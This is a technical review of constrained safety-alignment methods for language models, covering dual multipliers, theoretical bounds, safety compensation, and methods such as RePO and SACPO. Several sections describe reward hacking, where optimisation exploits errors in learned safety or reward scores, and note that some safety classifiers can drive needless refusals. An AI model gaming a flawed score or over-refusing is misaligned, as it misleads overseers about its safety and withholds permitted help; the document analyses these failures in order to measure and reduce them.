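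In 7 of the 14 experiments, the trained model fell short of at least one target. The poster by Zhang and colleagues presents these runs as satisfying multiple constraints, which is too generous if a constraint is a strict minimum. But a method that aims exactly at its targets will land slightly below about half of them by chance. If misses on the two targets were independent, about three-quarters of the runs, or 10 or 11 of the 14, would fall short of at least one, so 7 is somewhat better than expected.

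The safety buffer a developer adds to each margin therefore has to grow with the number of constraints. If the errors are purely random, a buffer of 1.6 standard errors gives 95% confidence for one constraint but only about 90% for two independent ones. A buffer of about 2 standard errors on each restores 95%.

The poster's plots of these experiments show that CAID can steer two scores at once towards quite different pairs of targets. Because the plots include only the iterative models, they do not show how much of this the one-shot multipliers would have achieved on their own.

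### The cost of repeating

The iterative method took Zhang and colleagues about 6 hours, 150 minutes (roughly 70%) more than the one-shot method. Training from scratch twice would have taken 7 hours, so the later rounds must have been much shorter than a full one-shot run. They can be shorter because each round continues from the previous model, and a small change in λ requires only a small change in the model.

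Each new margin needs its own sequence of rounds. At 6 hours each, seven margins take 42 hours, compared with about 25 for the one-shot method. Starting from a model trained for a nearby margin would probably reduce the 42 hours.

The extra time is worth spending only if the first model misses the required margin. A developer can train once with the one-shot multiplier, measure the slack on held-out prompts, and stop if the model meets the margin with enough room for measurement error. Otherwise, the trained model and its measured slack serve as the first round of CAID, so none of that work is wasted.

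When the shortfall is large, a simple way to find the cause before raising λ is to train for longer at the same λ. If safety keeps rising, the model was undertrained, and raising λ would risk the overshoot in the example above. If safety has stopped rising, the cause is the network or the value of λ, and updating λ is the right response.

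## What the theory guarantees for one pass and for many

Zhang and colleagues prove that one-shot and repeated training both come close to the best compliant policy if the network is flexible enough. This appears to be the first such guarantee for the one-shot method. The bounds are too loose for a developer to predict from them whether a model will meet its margin, and they are no better for repeated training than for a single pass.

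### All policies, or only one network's

The constrained problem is convex over the set of all policies, because any mixture of two policies is itself a policy, its average scores lie between theirs, and its KL penalty is no higher than the average of theirs. As shown earlier, the best objective value that a compliant policy can reach, P⋆, equals the minimum of the dual function D.

Over the weights of a network, the problem is not convex. Averaging two sets of weights does not give a model that mixes the two models' responses, and perhaps no setting of the weights does. Let P_p⋆ be the highest objective of any compliant setting of the weights, and D_p⋆ the minimum of the network's own dual function D_p. Then

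P_p⋆ ≤ D_p⋆ ≤ P⋆

The first inequality holds because a compliant policy's Lagrangian is never below its objective. The second holds because the policies a network can represent are a subset of all policies, so D_p never exceeds D. The difference D_p⋆ − P_p⋆ is the duality gap.

As an extreme case, suppose that in the three-response example with β = 1 and a margin of 0.8, a network can represent only two policies, π_λ at λ = 0.60 and λ = 2.00.

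| Policy | Slack | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder network policy (λ = 0.60) | −0.81 | 1.32 |
| Safer network policy (λ = 2.00) | +0.57 | −0.28 |
| Mixture, 41% bolder and 59% safer | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Best of all policies | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Here D_p is the higher of two straight lines, 1.32 − 0.81λ and −0.28 + 0.57λ. They cross at λ = 1.16, where D_p reaches its minimum of 0.38. Only the safer policy satisfies the constraint, so P_p⋆ is −0.28 and the duality gap is 0.66.

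### The parametrisation gap

The gap in this example is large because the network can represent so little. Zhang and colleagues measure this limitation with a number ν, the parametrisation gap. For every policy π, some setting of the weights must give a policy π_θ that satisfies two conditions on every prompt:

- The absolute differences between the probabilities that π and π_θ give to each response add up to at most ν.
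- The KL divergences of π and π_θ from the reference model differ by at most ν.

The idea comes from earlier work on classifiers and other predictors, including *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021). Language models need the condition on KL because a tiny shift in probability can change the penalty greatly. For example, moving 0.1% of the probability onto a response that the reference model gives with probability e^(−1000) adds about 1 to the KL divergence.

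The assumption is stated for every policy, including absurd ones, but the proofs use it only for policies of the form π_λ, which makes it much easier to accept.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ν is small because large transformers can approximate any function in a very general class. That argument gives no value of ν for a particular model, and nobody seems to have measured one. It also applies to networks whose weights can all change, but they used LoRA in the experiments with a single safety constraint, so the relevant ν is that of a more restricted network.

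### Why the duality gap is at most proportional to ν

Let M be the largest absolute value that the reward r or the constraint function h can take, and let ‖λ‖ be the sum of the multipliers. The proof starts by tightening every constraint by Mν and solving the tightened problem over all policies, which gives a solution π̃ with multipliers λ̃.

1. The tightened problem has no duality gap, so D(λ̃) = J(π̃) + Mν‖λ̃‖, where J is the objective.
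2. The network's dual function never exceeds D, so D_p⋆ ≤ D_p(λ̃) ≤ D(λ̃).
3. Some network policy lies within ν of π̃. Its slack differs from that of π̃ by at most Mν, which is exactly the room that the tightening created, so it meets the original constraints. Its objective is at most (M + β)ν lower than J(π̃), which gives P_p⋆ ≥ J(π̃) − (M + β)ν.

Subtracting the third line from the first two gives

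D_p⋆ − P_p⋆ ≤ (M + β + M‖λ̃‖) ν

The proof also requires at least one network policy to exceed every constraint's threshold by more than Mν. With scores up to 50 and ν = 0.01, this margin is half a point.

Zhang and colleagues then bound the difference D_p⋆ − P⋆ from above and below. Their upper bound is a positive multiple of ν, but it could be tightened to zero, since D_p⋆ never exceeds P⋆.

### From an error in value to an error in safety

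A small duality gap does not show that the trained model is safe enough. Suppose training at the one-shot multiplier λ⋆ finds the best policy the network can represent. By the same reasoning as in step 3, this policy's Lagrangian falls short of D(λ⋆) by e ≤ Cν, where C = M + β + M‖λ⋆‖. We still need to bound how far its slack u can be from the slack s of the ideal policy π_λ⋆, given this shortfall.

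Zhang and colleagues answer this by studying how the best objective changes as the constraints move, which requires an additional feasibility assumption. A shorter argument gives the same bound without that assumption. Let L_D be the largest curvature of D, which for one constraint is the largest average variance of the safety scores divided by β. At any other multiplier λ′, D is at least as high as the trained model's Lagrangian and at most as high as a parabola with curvature L_D:

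D(λ⋆) − e + (λ′ − λ⋆)u ≤ D(λ′) ≤ D(λ⋆) + (λ′ − λ⋆)s + (L_D / 2)(λ′ − λ⋆)²

Choosing λ′ − λ⋆ = (u − s) / L_D gives (u − s)² ≤ 2L_D e, and therefore

|u − s| ≤ √(2 L_D C ν)

This is why the safety error grows with the square root of ν, while the error in value grows with ν. Halving the bound on the safety error requires dividing ν by four.

The error in the objective follows directly. The trained model's objective differs from the optimum by e + λ⋆(u − s), because each point of safety is worth λ⋆ points of objective. The bound is therefore

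‖λ⋆‖ √(2 L_D C ν) + Cν

In their theorem on the one-shot method, Zhang and colleagues leave out the factor ‖λ⋆‖, although the proof in their appendix includes it. The theorem as stated therefore follows from the proof only if the multipliers add up to at most 1. Huang and colleagues used multipliers of up to 2, for which the main term should be twice as large.

### How large the bounds are

Some plausible numbers give a sense of scale. Zhang and colleagues plot safety scores on an axis from −50 to 30, so M = 50 is reasonable, and they trained with β = 0.1. If we also assume that λ = 1, ν = 0.01, and the safety scores of responses to the same prompt have a variance of 25, then L_D is 250.

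| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Gap in value | 1.0 |
| Safety error, one pass | 22 |
| Error in the objective, one pass | 23 |

The margins in the experiments ranged from 3 to 9 points. An untrained reference model misses a margin of 9 by 9 points, so a bound of 22 points would hold even if training had no effect on safety. In practice, the worst one-shot model missed its margin by 2.7 points. Lowering the bound to half a point would require a ν of about 0.000005.

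The result depends heavily on the variance. Huang and colleagues' published predictions imply a maximum curvature of about 7.4 rather than 250, which would give a bound of 3.8. But as explained earlier, those predictions may reflect a sample of 128 responses more than the true dual function.

Most of the looseness comes from estimating e by Cν. In the earlier example of an imperfect trainer, the model moved 80% of the way to π_λ⋆, and its slack was wrong by 0.16. Its Lagrangian was 0.012 below the maximum, and with e = 0.012 the inequality (u − s)² ≤ 2L_D e gives a slack error of at most 0.19, close to the actual error. The probabilities of the two policies differ by 0.127 in total. Using this number for ν gives an estimated e of 0.68, about 55 times too high, and raises the bound on the slack error to 1.4. Cν is so much larger because it is calculated as if all the misplaced probability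 fell on the most extreme scores and always lowered the Lagrangian. The Lagrangian is flat near its maximum, so small displacements lower it very little.

Measuring the network's limits by KL divergence instead of by the loss e would give a sharper result. The loss e equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from π_λ⋆. If that divergence is κ and the largest variance is V, the safety error is at most √(2Vκ), a bound that contains neither M nor β. With V = 25 and κ = 0.01, the bound is 0.7 points. But divergences add up along a response, so an average of 0.005 per word over 200 words makes κ = 1 and raises the bound to 7 points.

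### What such a bound is good for

The theorems imply that a constraint is harder to meet when it has a large multiplier, as demanding constraints do, because this raises C. A weak KL penalty also makes constraints harder to meet, by raising L_D. A more flexible network lowers ν and reduces every error.

Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, tested the prediction about flexibility on a small classifier. It had to predict whether offenders would reoffend, and its output had to change little when a person's recorded race or gender was altered. The researchers varied the model's capacity by compressing its input. The largest constraint violation fell by up to a factor of ten as capacity grew. This supports the direction of the effect the theory predicts, though a two-layer network is much simpler than a language model.

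For a particular model, a developer can get a more useful guarantee from the dual function. D(λ) is an upper bound on every compliant policy's objective, so the difference between D(λ) and a compliant model's objective limits how much better any other compliant model could be. In the imperfect-trainer example, no compliant model could beat the final model by more than 0.003. This check doesn't involve ν, but it needs a good estimate of D. Estimates from a few responses per prompt are too low on average, which makes a model look closer to the optimum than it is.

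### One pass against many

Repeated training aims for λ_p⋆, the multiplier that minimises the network's own dual function. For a network trained perfectly at λ_p⋆, Zhang and colleagues bound the safety error by

2 √((L_D + L_D² / μ)(M + β + M‖λ_p⋆‖) ν)

where μ is the curvature of D at λ⋆. If the two multipliers are about the same size, this is at least twice the one-shot bound. With the numbers above it is 45 when μ equals L_D, and 105 when μ is a tenth of L_D.

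The one-shot bound does not contain μ. Both theorems compare a trained model with the best of all policies, and λ⋆ is the right multiplier for that policy. Using λ_p⋆ instead adds a second error, which is larger when D is flat because λ⋆ and λ_p⋆ can then lie further apart.

The one-shot guarantee is stronger, so these theorems give no reason to prefer iteration. But iteration's higher upper bound doesn't mean that it does worse. The case for iterating therefore rests on the experiments.

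The theorems leave out a simple argument, which works only if the network has a single best policy at λ_p⋆. The slope of D_p there is that policy's slack. Since λ_p⋆ minimises D_p, every constraint with a positive multiplier holds exactly and the others hold too, and no compliant setting of the weights has a higher objective than this policy. One-shot training lacks this property because it sets the slack of π_λ⋆ to zero, not the network's.

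### Noisy updates and unfinished training

So far, training has been perfect and the multiplier has reached its target. Zhang and colleagues relax both assumptions. They let the measured slack contain random error, and they let each round of training stop up to ε below the highest Lagrangian that the network can reach. The lowest value of D_p visited so far then eventually comes within

ηS² / 2 + ε

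of the minimum, where η is the step size and S² bounds the average squared length of the measured slack. While D_p is further above its minimum than this, each update brings λ closer to λ_p⋆ on average. That cannot go on for ever, because a distance cannot fall below zero.

The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many rounds. Summing the same inequality over T rounds gives a finite version, which adds R² / (2ηT) to the bound on the average excess, where R is the initial distance from λ_p⋆. If λ starts 0.5 away and the measured slacks are about 2 points, the average excess after four rounds with the best step size can be as large as 0.5 + ε.

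With a single constraint, Zhang and colleagues ran four rounds, each making one pass over the training data. The one-shot runs also made four passes, so the iterative models had no more training than the one-shot models. The iterative runs took 150 minutes longer because of the time spent generating and scoring responses. A single pass may leave ε large, and Zhang and colleagues do not report an estimate of it.

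Their final theorem turns this excess into a bound on safety, but the term for step size and unfinished training is missing a factor of L_D² / 2 that their own proof implies. Without it, the units don't match, because the formula adds a squared multiplier to a squared safety score. With L_D = μ = 250 and an excess of 0.5, the printed bound stays at 45, as if imperfect training had no effect, while the corrected bound is 50. Elenter and colleagues, who prove a similar result for constrained learning in general, do scale these terms by the curvature.

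The theorem also applies only to the policy that perfect training would produce at the best multiplier visited, not to the policy that training actually returned there. It does not cover the last round either. Li and colleagues describe last-iterate guarantees for such updates as an open question, which their own method addresses.

### When the multiplier is right and the model is not

In the two-policy example, the policies tie for best at λ = 1.16, so training may return either. One violates the constraint by 0.81, and the other satisfies it with 0.57 to spare. Below 1.16, training returns the policy that violates the constraint, so λ rises. Above 1.16, it returns the one that satisfies it, so λ falls. With small steps, λ settles near the right value, but the model keeps switching between the two policies.

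Such ties are common because the minimum of a function made of straight lines usually lies where two of them cross. In Elenter and colleagues' fairness experiment, at least one constraint was violated in 85% of the iterations after accuracy had settled. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) adds that the last model can violate its constraints by more than a model trained without any.

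The traditional solution is to keep several models and choose one at random for each prompt. In the two-policy example, using the bolder policy 41% of the time meets the constraint exactly. The mixture's objective is 0.58, close to the maximum of 0.60 over all policies and far above the −0.28 of the only network policy that meets the constraint. It is also higher than the average of the two policies' objectives, 0.38, because mixing lowers the KL penalty.

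Elenter and colleagues object that storing every model is impractical and that choosing one at random makes decisions harder to explain. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) partly solves the storage problem by using linear programming to choose the mixing weights, so that at most m + 1 models are needed for m constraints. In tests on classifiers, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* found that these small mixtures did better on the training data than mixtures of all the models, partly because many early models were poor. For a language model trained with LoRA, a developer would have to store only m + 1 sets of small matrices and one copy of the original weights.

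Mixing models may also be unnecessary. In the fairness experiment, the last model and a random mixture had similar accuracy and constraint violations, as the theory predicts for a sufficiently flexible network.

With several constraints, each tied policy may violate a different constraint. Suppose two models tie at λ_p⋆. One exceeds the harmlessness target by 0.3 and misses the humour target by 0.3, and the other does the reverse. Neither model meets both targets, but an equal mixture of the two does.

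This case exposes an error in the duality-gap proof. Before the three steps given above, Zhang and colleagues claim that at least one of the best policies at λ_p⋆ meets every constraint. They reason that otherwise no mixture of the policies' slacks could be zero, which would contradict the optimality of λ_p⋆. This reasoning is correct for one constraint, where all the slacks would be negative, but fails for two, because slacks of (0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3) average to zero. The theorem still holds, since the rest of the proof never uses the claim and constructs a compliant policy by tightening the constraints. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* includes a similar claim in the result of its main theorem, and the same objection seems to apply there.

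A developer with several constraints therefore cannot conclude that a model satisfies them because a multiplier has stopped changing. The developer has to measure the slack of each constraint on the model that will be deployed.

### Errors in the scores

All these bounds take the reward and safety scores as correct. Huang and colleagues prove a separate result for one-shot alignment with imperfect score models, though only over all policies. Let ε_g be the root-mean-square error in the difference between two safety scores, measured on pairs of reference responses to the same prompt. Then the true safety gain is at least

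b − (√(1/2) + √(1/2 + χ²)) ε_g

Here χ² is the average of (π / π_ref)² over the reference model's responses, minus one. It measures how much the trained policy favours responses that were rare when the score model's accuracy was measured.

In the three-response example, χ² is 0.41, so the true gain can fall short by at most 1.7 times ε_g. If combined scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the factor is about 8 when τ is twice β, about 91 when τ is three times β, and around 5 × 10²¹ when τ = 1 and β = 0.1. In the main text, Huang and colleagues state only that the shortfall is of the order of ε_g, which omits this factor. The guarantee is useful when the trained model stays close to the reference model. At the weak KL penalties used in the experiments, it is almost uninformative unless the scores vary very little.

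## What a constraint on an average score leaves unprotected

A model can satisfy its safety constraint exactly and still give dangerous answers. Very safe answers can offset dangerous ones in the average score, the safety model can score a harmful answer as safe, and users can send prompts unlike those used in training. Each of these problems has a partial remedy.

### Safe answers that offset dangerous ones

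Suppose users send a harmless prompt and a dangerous one equally often, and the reference model gives each of the two possible responses half the time. Scores above zero count as safe, and β = 1.

| Prompt | Response | Reward r | Safety score g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Plain answer | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless | Heavily hedged answer | 0 | 5 |
| Dangerous | Full answer | 4 | −5 |
| Dangerous | Refusal | 0 | 1 |

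If the developer requires an average safety score of at least zero, as in Safe RLHF, the right multiplier is 0.53. The trained model then answers the dangerous prompt in full 69% of the time, up from 50% before training. Its average score is −3.1 on that prompt and +3.1 on the harmless one, so the constraint holds exactly. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* calls this offsetting "safety compensation".

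Raising the required average helps, but it makes the model more cautious everywhere, even where its answers are already harmless, because moving a harmless answer from 1 to 5 raises the average as much as moving a dangerous one from −3 to 1. As a remedy, Peng and colleagues propose rectified policy optimisation (RePO), which penalises only the amount by which a response's score falls below zero, so all responses above zero count the same.

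| Training | Hedged answers to the harmless prompt | Refusals of the dangerous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 50% | 50% |
| Average of at least 0 (λ = 0.53) | 53% | 31% |
| Average of at least 2.7 (λ = 1.17) | 94% | 95% |
| Rectified penalty (λ = 1.40) | 12% | 95% |

In practice, RePO trains on reward alone for the safe responses in each sampled batch, and on reward minus λ times cost for the unsafe ones. After each batch, λ rises in proportion to the average violation. It never falls, because RePO is designed to eliminate violations entirely, which no finite λ achieves under a KL penalty. Peng and colleagues therefore cap λ and do not treat it as a true multiplier.

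The one-shot method can use the same idea if the developer tolerates a small average violation. The rectified score, min(g, 0), is also a function of the response, so it can replace g in the dual function. In the example, allowing an average violation of 0.12 points gives the last row of the table. However, the rectified score needs a meaningful zero, so the developer needs safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons.

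Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies DPO for one goal and then the other. All three started from Alpaca-7B.

| Model | Average cost | Safe responses, training cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

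Safe RLHF brought the average cost to −12.5, against a limit of zero, yet about one response in eleven was still unsafe according to the cost model used in training. RePO more than halved that share, although its average cost was only slightly lower. It also raised the average reward by 1.01, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the other two models were existing public releases. But RePO also did best when Peng and colleagues applied all three methods to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where 91.5% of its responses were safe, compared with 76.7% for Safe RLHF.

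### A separate requirement for every prompt

Another remedy is to give each prompt its own constraint and multiplier. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) did this for supervised fine-tuning. The trained model had to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model on ordinary instructions. The probability it gave to a refusal also had to be at least a set minimum on every unsafe training prompt and at most a set maximum on every safe one.

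Because a network's training problem is not convex, they add a squared penalty for constraint violations to the usual Lagrangian. This penalty can close the duality gap. They also offer a version that relaxes the requirement on individual prompts in exchange for a penalty, so that a few impossible or mislabelled examples do not dominate training.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures the tail, here as the average loss over the worst 5% of test examples. In the safety task, CVaR was 0.09 with separate constraints and 0.31 with an average constraint. The model with separate constraints refused every held-out unsafe prompt and lost 5% of its win rate on ordinary instructions. Average constraints and SafeDPO, a safety variant of DPO, lost 9% at the same refusal rate. In a search-ranking task, tightening the average constraint did not remove the long tail of violations.

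These results come from models of at most 7 billion parameters. The method needs someone to label each training prompt as safe or unsafe. A new prompt has no multiplier of its own, so whether the protection carries over to it depends on how well the network generalises.

The one-shot calculation also works with a separate constraint on each prompt, because the dual function splits into one problem per prompt. In the example, requiring an average score of at least zero on each prompt gives λ = 0 for the harmless prompt and λ = 0.93 for the dangerous one. The model then refuses the dangerous prompt 83% of the time. The other 17% of its answers to that prompt are still dangerous, because the refusals offset them in the prompt's average. Each multiplier would also depend on the sampled responses to a single prompt, which would worsen the estimation problems described earlier.

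In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) constrain the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of the trained model's responses and of the reference model's responses, compare the two lists rank by rank, and require the overall improvement to reach a minimum. As written, the constraint does not count the ranks where the trained model is worse. If the reference costs are 0 and 0 and the trained model's are −20 and 15, the measured improvement is 10 even though the worse response has become far more harmful. With equal weight on all ranks, the constraint is weaker than one on the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues prove a guarantee that is useful only if such reversals are small, which they say is typical near the end of training.

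Putting all the weight on the highest costs largely avoids the problem. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model used in training classified 97% of responses as safe with that weighting, compared with 92% with equal weights and 93% with Safe RLHF.

### When the safety score is wrong

All of these remedies still rely on learned scores. Let e be the true safety score of a response minus its learned score, and let ρ = π / π_ref be the factor by which training changes the response's probability. Then

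true safety gain = learned safety gain + Cov(ρ, e)

where the covariance is over the reference model's responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Errors do harm when training favours responses that the safety model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about rewards: a score that is too high by a constant ranks responses perfectly well, so optimising it does no damage.

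A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of ρ is √χ² and that of e is ε_g / √2, where χ² and ε_g are the distance from the reference model and the score error in the earlier bound for imperfect score models. If the model meets its margin b according to the learned scores, its true gain is therefore at least

b − √(χ² / 2) · ε_g

Huang and colleagues prove a robustness theorem that has the larger factor (1 + √(1 + χ²)) / √2 in place of √(χ² / 2), after converting their divergence, which is half the usual χ². The form given earlier used χ² without halving it and is looser still. Both factors grow at the same rate, but √(χ² / 2) is zero when the model has not moved from the reference model, as it should be.

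A stricter margin requires a larger multiplier, which moves the model further from the reference model and raises χ². The table shows the effect in the three-response example from the derivation, with β = 1.

| Margin b | χ² | Guaranteed gain if ε_g = 0.5 | Guaranteed gain if ε_g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 1.70 | 3.09 | 1.08 | 0.46 |

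With the smaller error, a developer who wants a true gain of 0.8 can train for a margin of 1.15. With the larger error, no margin guarantees 0.8, because the guaranteed gain peaks at about 0.55 and then falls as the safety margin increases.

A smaller β has a similar effect because it makes the model concentrate on the highest-scoring responses. At a margin of 0.8, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises χ² from 0.41 to 1.97 and more than doubles the possible loss. With only three responses, χ² cannot exceed 4, but it has no such practical limit for a language model.

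The error ε_g is also an average over the reference model's responses, so it barely reflects errors on rare ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a poor answer that appears 2% of the time but has the highest learned reward, alongside two better answers that each appear 49% of the time. Suppose the poor answer's learned reward is 0.2 points above the best answer's. Before training, the best answer is about 24 times as likely as the poor one. Training with β = 0.1 reduces this ratio to 3.3, and with β = 0.05 the poor answer becomes more than twice as likely as the best one.

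### Evidence of errors in learned scores

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured this effect without training a model. For each of 714 harmful test prompts, they sampled responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and kept the one with the highest reward. A separate classifier judged 9.1% of the selected responses unsafe with one candidate per prompt and 13.4% with 256. The reward came from the Beaver model that Huang and colleagues also used. With a different reward model and the same candidates and filter, the rate fell to 6.8%.

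Requiring every response to pass a filter is stricter than constraining the average score, but it does not solve the problem of wrong scores. Wachi and colleagues prove that staying close to the accepted reference responses limits the damage, but the limit can be loose. If 1% of those responses are unsafe and the χ² divergence from them is 1, up to 11% of the final responses may be unsafe. Staying close also cannot remove the original 1%.

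Recent studies of reward training found similar failures. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model's training score on medical questions rose to 72%, while its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 as its training score rose. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01, so a small logged value does not prove that a model is safe, although the divergence over a whole answer may be larger. Neither experiment included a safety constraint, but a safety score used as a training target could fail in the same way.

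*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also gives direct evidence against the Safe RLHF cost model, finding that it reacts to alarming words. The model rated as unsafe a reply that refused to help with data theft and called the method "dangerous and unethical". The paper traces part of the problem to the training data. A prompt with k responses has k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so training the model to rank one safe response below another can lead it to score the lower one as unsafe. RePO needs a cost of zero to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, and these errors make that threshold less reliable.

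Their remedy is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, which agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. The classifier treats any potentially harmful information as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, which could encourage needless refusals. Their training method still constrains only the average score.

The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* trains a model against a pessimistic upper estimate of its average cost, then tests it on held-out prompts and returns "no solution found" if the upper confidence bound is too high. This protects against an unlucky sample but not against a faulty cost model. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 points, a 95% bound from 1,000 responses adds only about half a point to the average. More responses would shrink that margin without making the scores more accurate.

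Developers can also collect new human feedback on the trained model's responses and retrain the score models. The new feedback covers responses that training has made common, which the original data may have barely included. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Prompts outside the training set

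Even with perfect scores, an average constraint holds only for a particular mix of prompts. In the example at the start of this section, the model with λ = 0.53 has an average safety score of zero when half the prompts are dangerous. If that share rises to 80%, the average drops to −1.9 without any change in the model. The model trained with the rectified penalty has a positive average on each of the two prompts, so its overall average stays positive for any mix of them, but not necessarily for new prompts.

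The GPT-4 column in the results from Peng and colleagues comes mostly from other safety test sets. Every model gave a far lower share of safe responses there, with Safe RLHF dropping from 90.6% to 51.2%. Both the prompts and the judge changed, and the figures don't separate their effects. The untrained model's share also fell by nearly half, which suggests that the second test was harder or the judge stricter. The ranking changed too, as SACPO did worse than Safe RLHF according to the training cost model but better according to GPT-4, while RePO came first on both measures.

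Chittepu and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the less harmful of two responses. Much of Safe RLHF's benefit carried over to these prompts, since it beat the model before alignment in 68% of comparisons and lost in 12%. The version that concentrates on the highest costs beat Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and lost in 25%, with the rest tied, but that lead is smaller than the variation between training runs. Two other versions that give more weight to high costs led Safe RLHF more clearly, by about 8 and 10 points, while the version with equal weights did slightly worse than Safe RLHF.

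Human raters preferred the model from Pandit and colleagues to earlier ones in about 60% of comparisons, on both ordinary and adversarial prompts. Such comparisons show which model is safer but not whether either is safe enough, since both responses to a prompt may be harmful.

### What to measure before relying on a constraint

A careful evaluator would ask for the share of unsafe responses and the average score of the worst few per cent, separately for each kind of request. Estimating a small share takes far more data than estimating an average. If 1,000 independently drawn prompts produce no unsafe response, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3,000 in a million. Sampling each prompt only once will also usually miss a dangerous answer that the prompt produces 5% of the time. It takes about 60 samples of that prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

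The scores should come from a model that played no part in calculating λ, labelling the training pairs or choosing the final version. Human raters should then check a random sample of both the responses this model flags and those it passes. Suppose it flags 4% of responses, and raters find that 60% of the flagged responses and 1% of the others are unsafe. The true rate of unsafe responses is then about 3.4%, and the model passed more than a quarter of them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also recommends calibration checks, which are most useful on the trained model's own responses, where the score model is most likely to be wrong.

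The prompts need to be new as well. One set should resemble what users send, and another should contain adversarial requests that the developers did not use for tuning. A third set, made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous, would show whether the model has met its constraint by refusing or hedging unnecessarily.

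## Choosing between this and other constrained methods

Most alternatives to the one-shot and iterative methods also limit an average safety score, and they differ mainly in how they find the multiplier λ. The exception is SafeDPO, which is designed to rule out every unsafe response and has no multiplier.

### A full training run for every multiplier

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) introduced constrained DPO, the closest precursor of the methods described so far. Like CAID, it alternates between training with DPO and adjusting λ from the measured slack, but it starts from a guessed λ.

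Constrained DPO returns the model with the highest average reward among those that met the constraint, rather than the last one trained. The choice still needs checking on fresh prompts, as with CAID.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 15,000 comparisons and required an average cost of at most zero. At λ = 1, the average cost was −9.47 and the average reward was 2.90. At λ = 0.4, the average cost was −0.58 and the average reward was 4.26, so they preferred the second model. But its costs had a standard deviation of 16.7 points. If the costs roughly followed a bell curve, nearly half of its responses had a cost above zero, which usually marks a response as unsafe. The first Safe RLHF model had an average cost of −11.64 and an average reward of only 0.39, but it started from a different base model and was much safer than the limit required.

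### One goal after the other

SACPO (stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation) needs no score models. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, train a model for helpfulness and then train the result for safety. The closed-form policy explains why this works. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) · exp(λg(x, y) / β)

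The product of the first two factors is, up to a constant, the model π_r that perfect DPO training on helpfulness produces. Perfect DPO training on safety then supplies the third factor, if it uses π_r as the reference model and β/λ in place of β. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the developer can also train for safety first, with β/λ, and then for helpfulness, with β.

In the three-response example, with β = 1 and λ = 1.20, both orders lead to the constrained optimum:

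| Stage | Full answer | Cautious answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After helpfulness | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| After helpfulness, then safety | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| After safety | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| After safety, then helpfulness | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The argument holds for the KL penalty but not for other divergences in general, because they do not turn a sum of scores into a product of factors.

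The two datasets need not share any prompts, and a developer can apply the safety step to a model that someone else has already made helpful. The steps can also use different algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable.

In tests on Alpaca-7B with GPT-4 as the judge, SACPO did better than Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and safety when its safety step used DPO. It did much worse when that step used KTO, and Wachi and colleagues do not know why. The safety test had only 83 prompts, so a win rate near 80% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

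The order made little difference in most of their runs, but one model trained for safety first did badly. They suggest that the network could not represent the ideal policy or that training did not reach it. A simpler explanation is that this model had a penalty of 0.01 in both steps, whereas every model trained for helpfulness first had one of 0.1 in its helpfulness step. These settings lead to different policies even in theory, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that order is irrelevant.

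SACPO's main weakness is that it has no procedure for finding the multiplier λ, so Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values. Their bound on constraint violations grows exponentially with the error in λ. With β = 0.1 and scores of up to 20 points, an error of 0.1 in λ contributes a factor of e^40, which makes the bound useless. The one-shot calculation could supply λ if its safety scores have the same scale as the differences implied by the safety comparisons.

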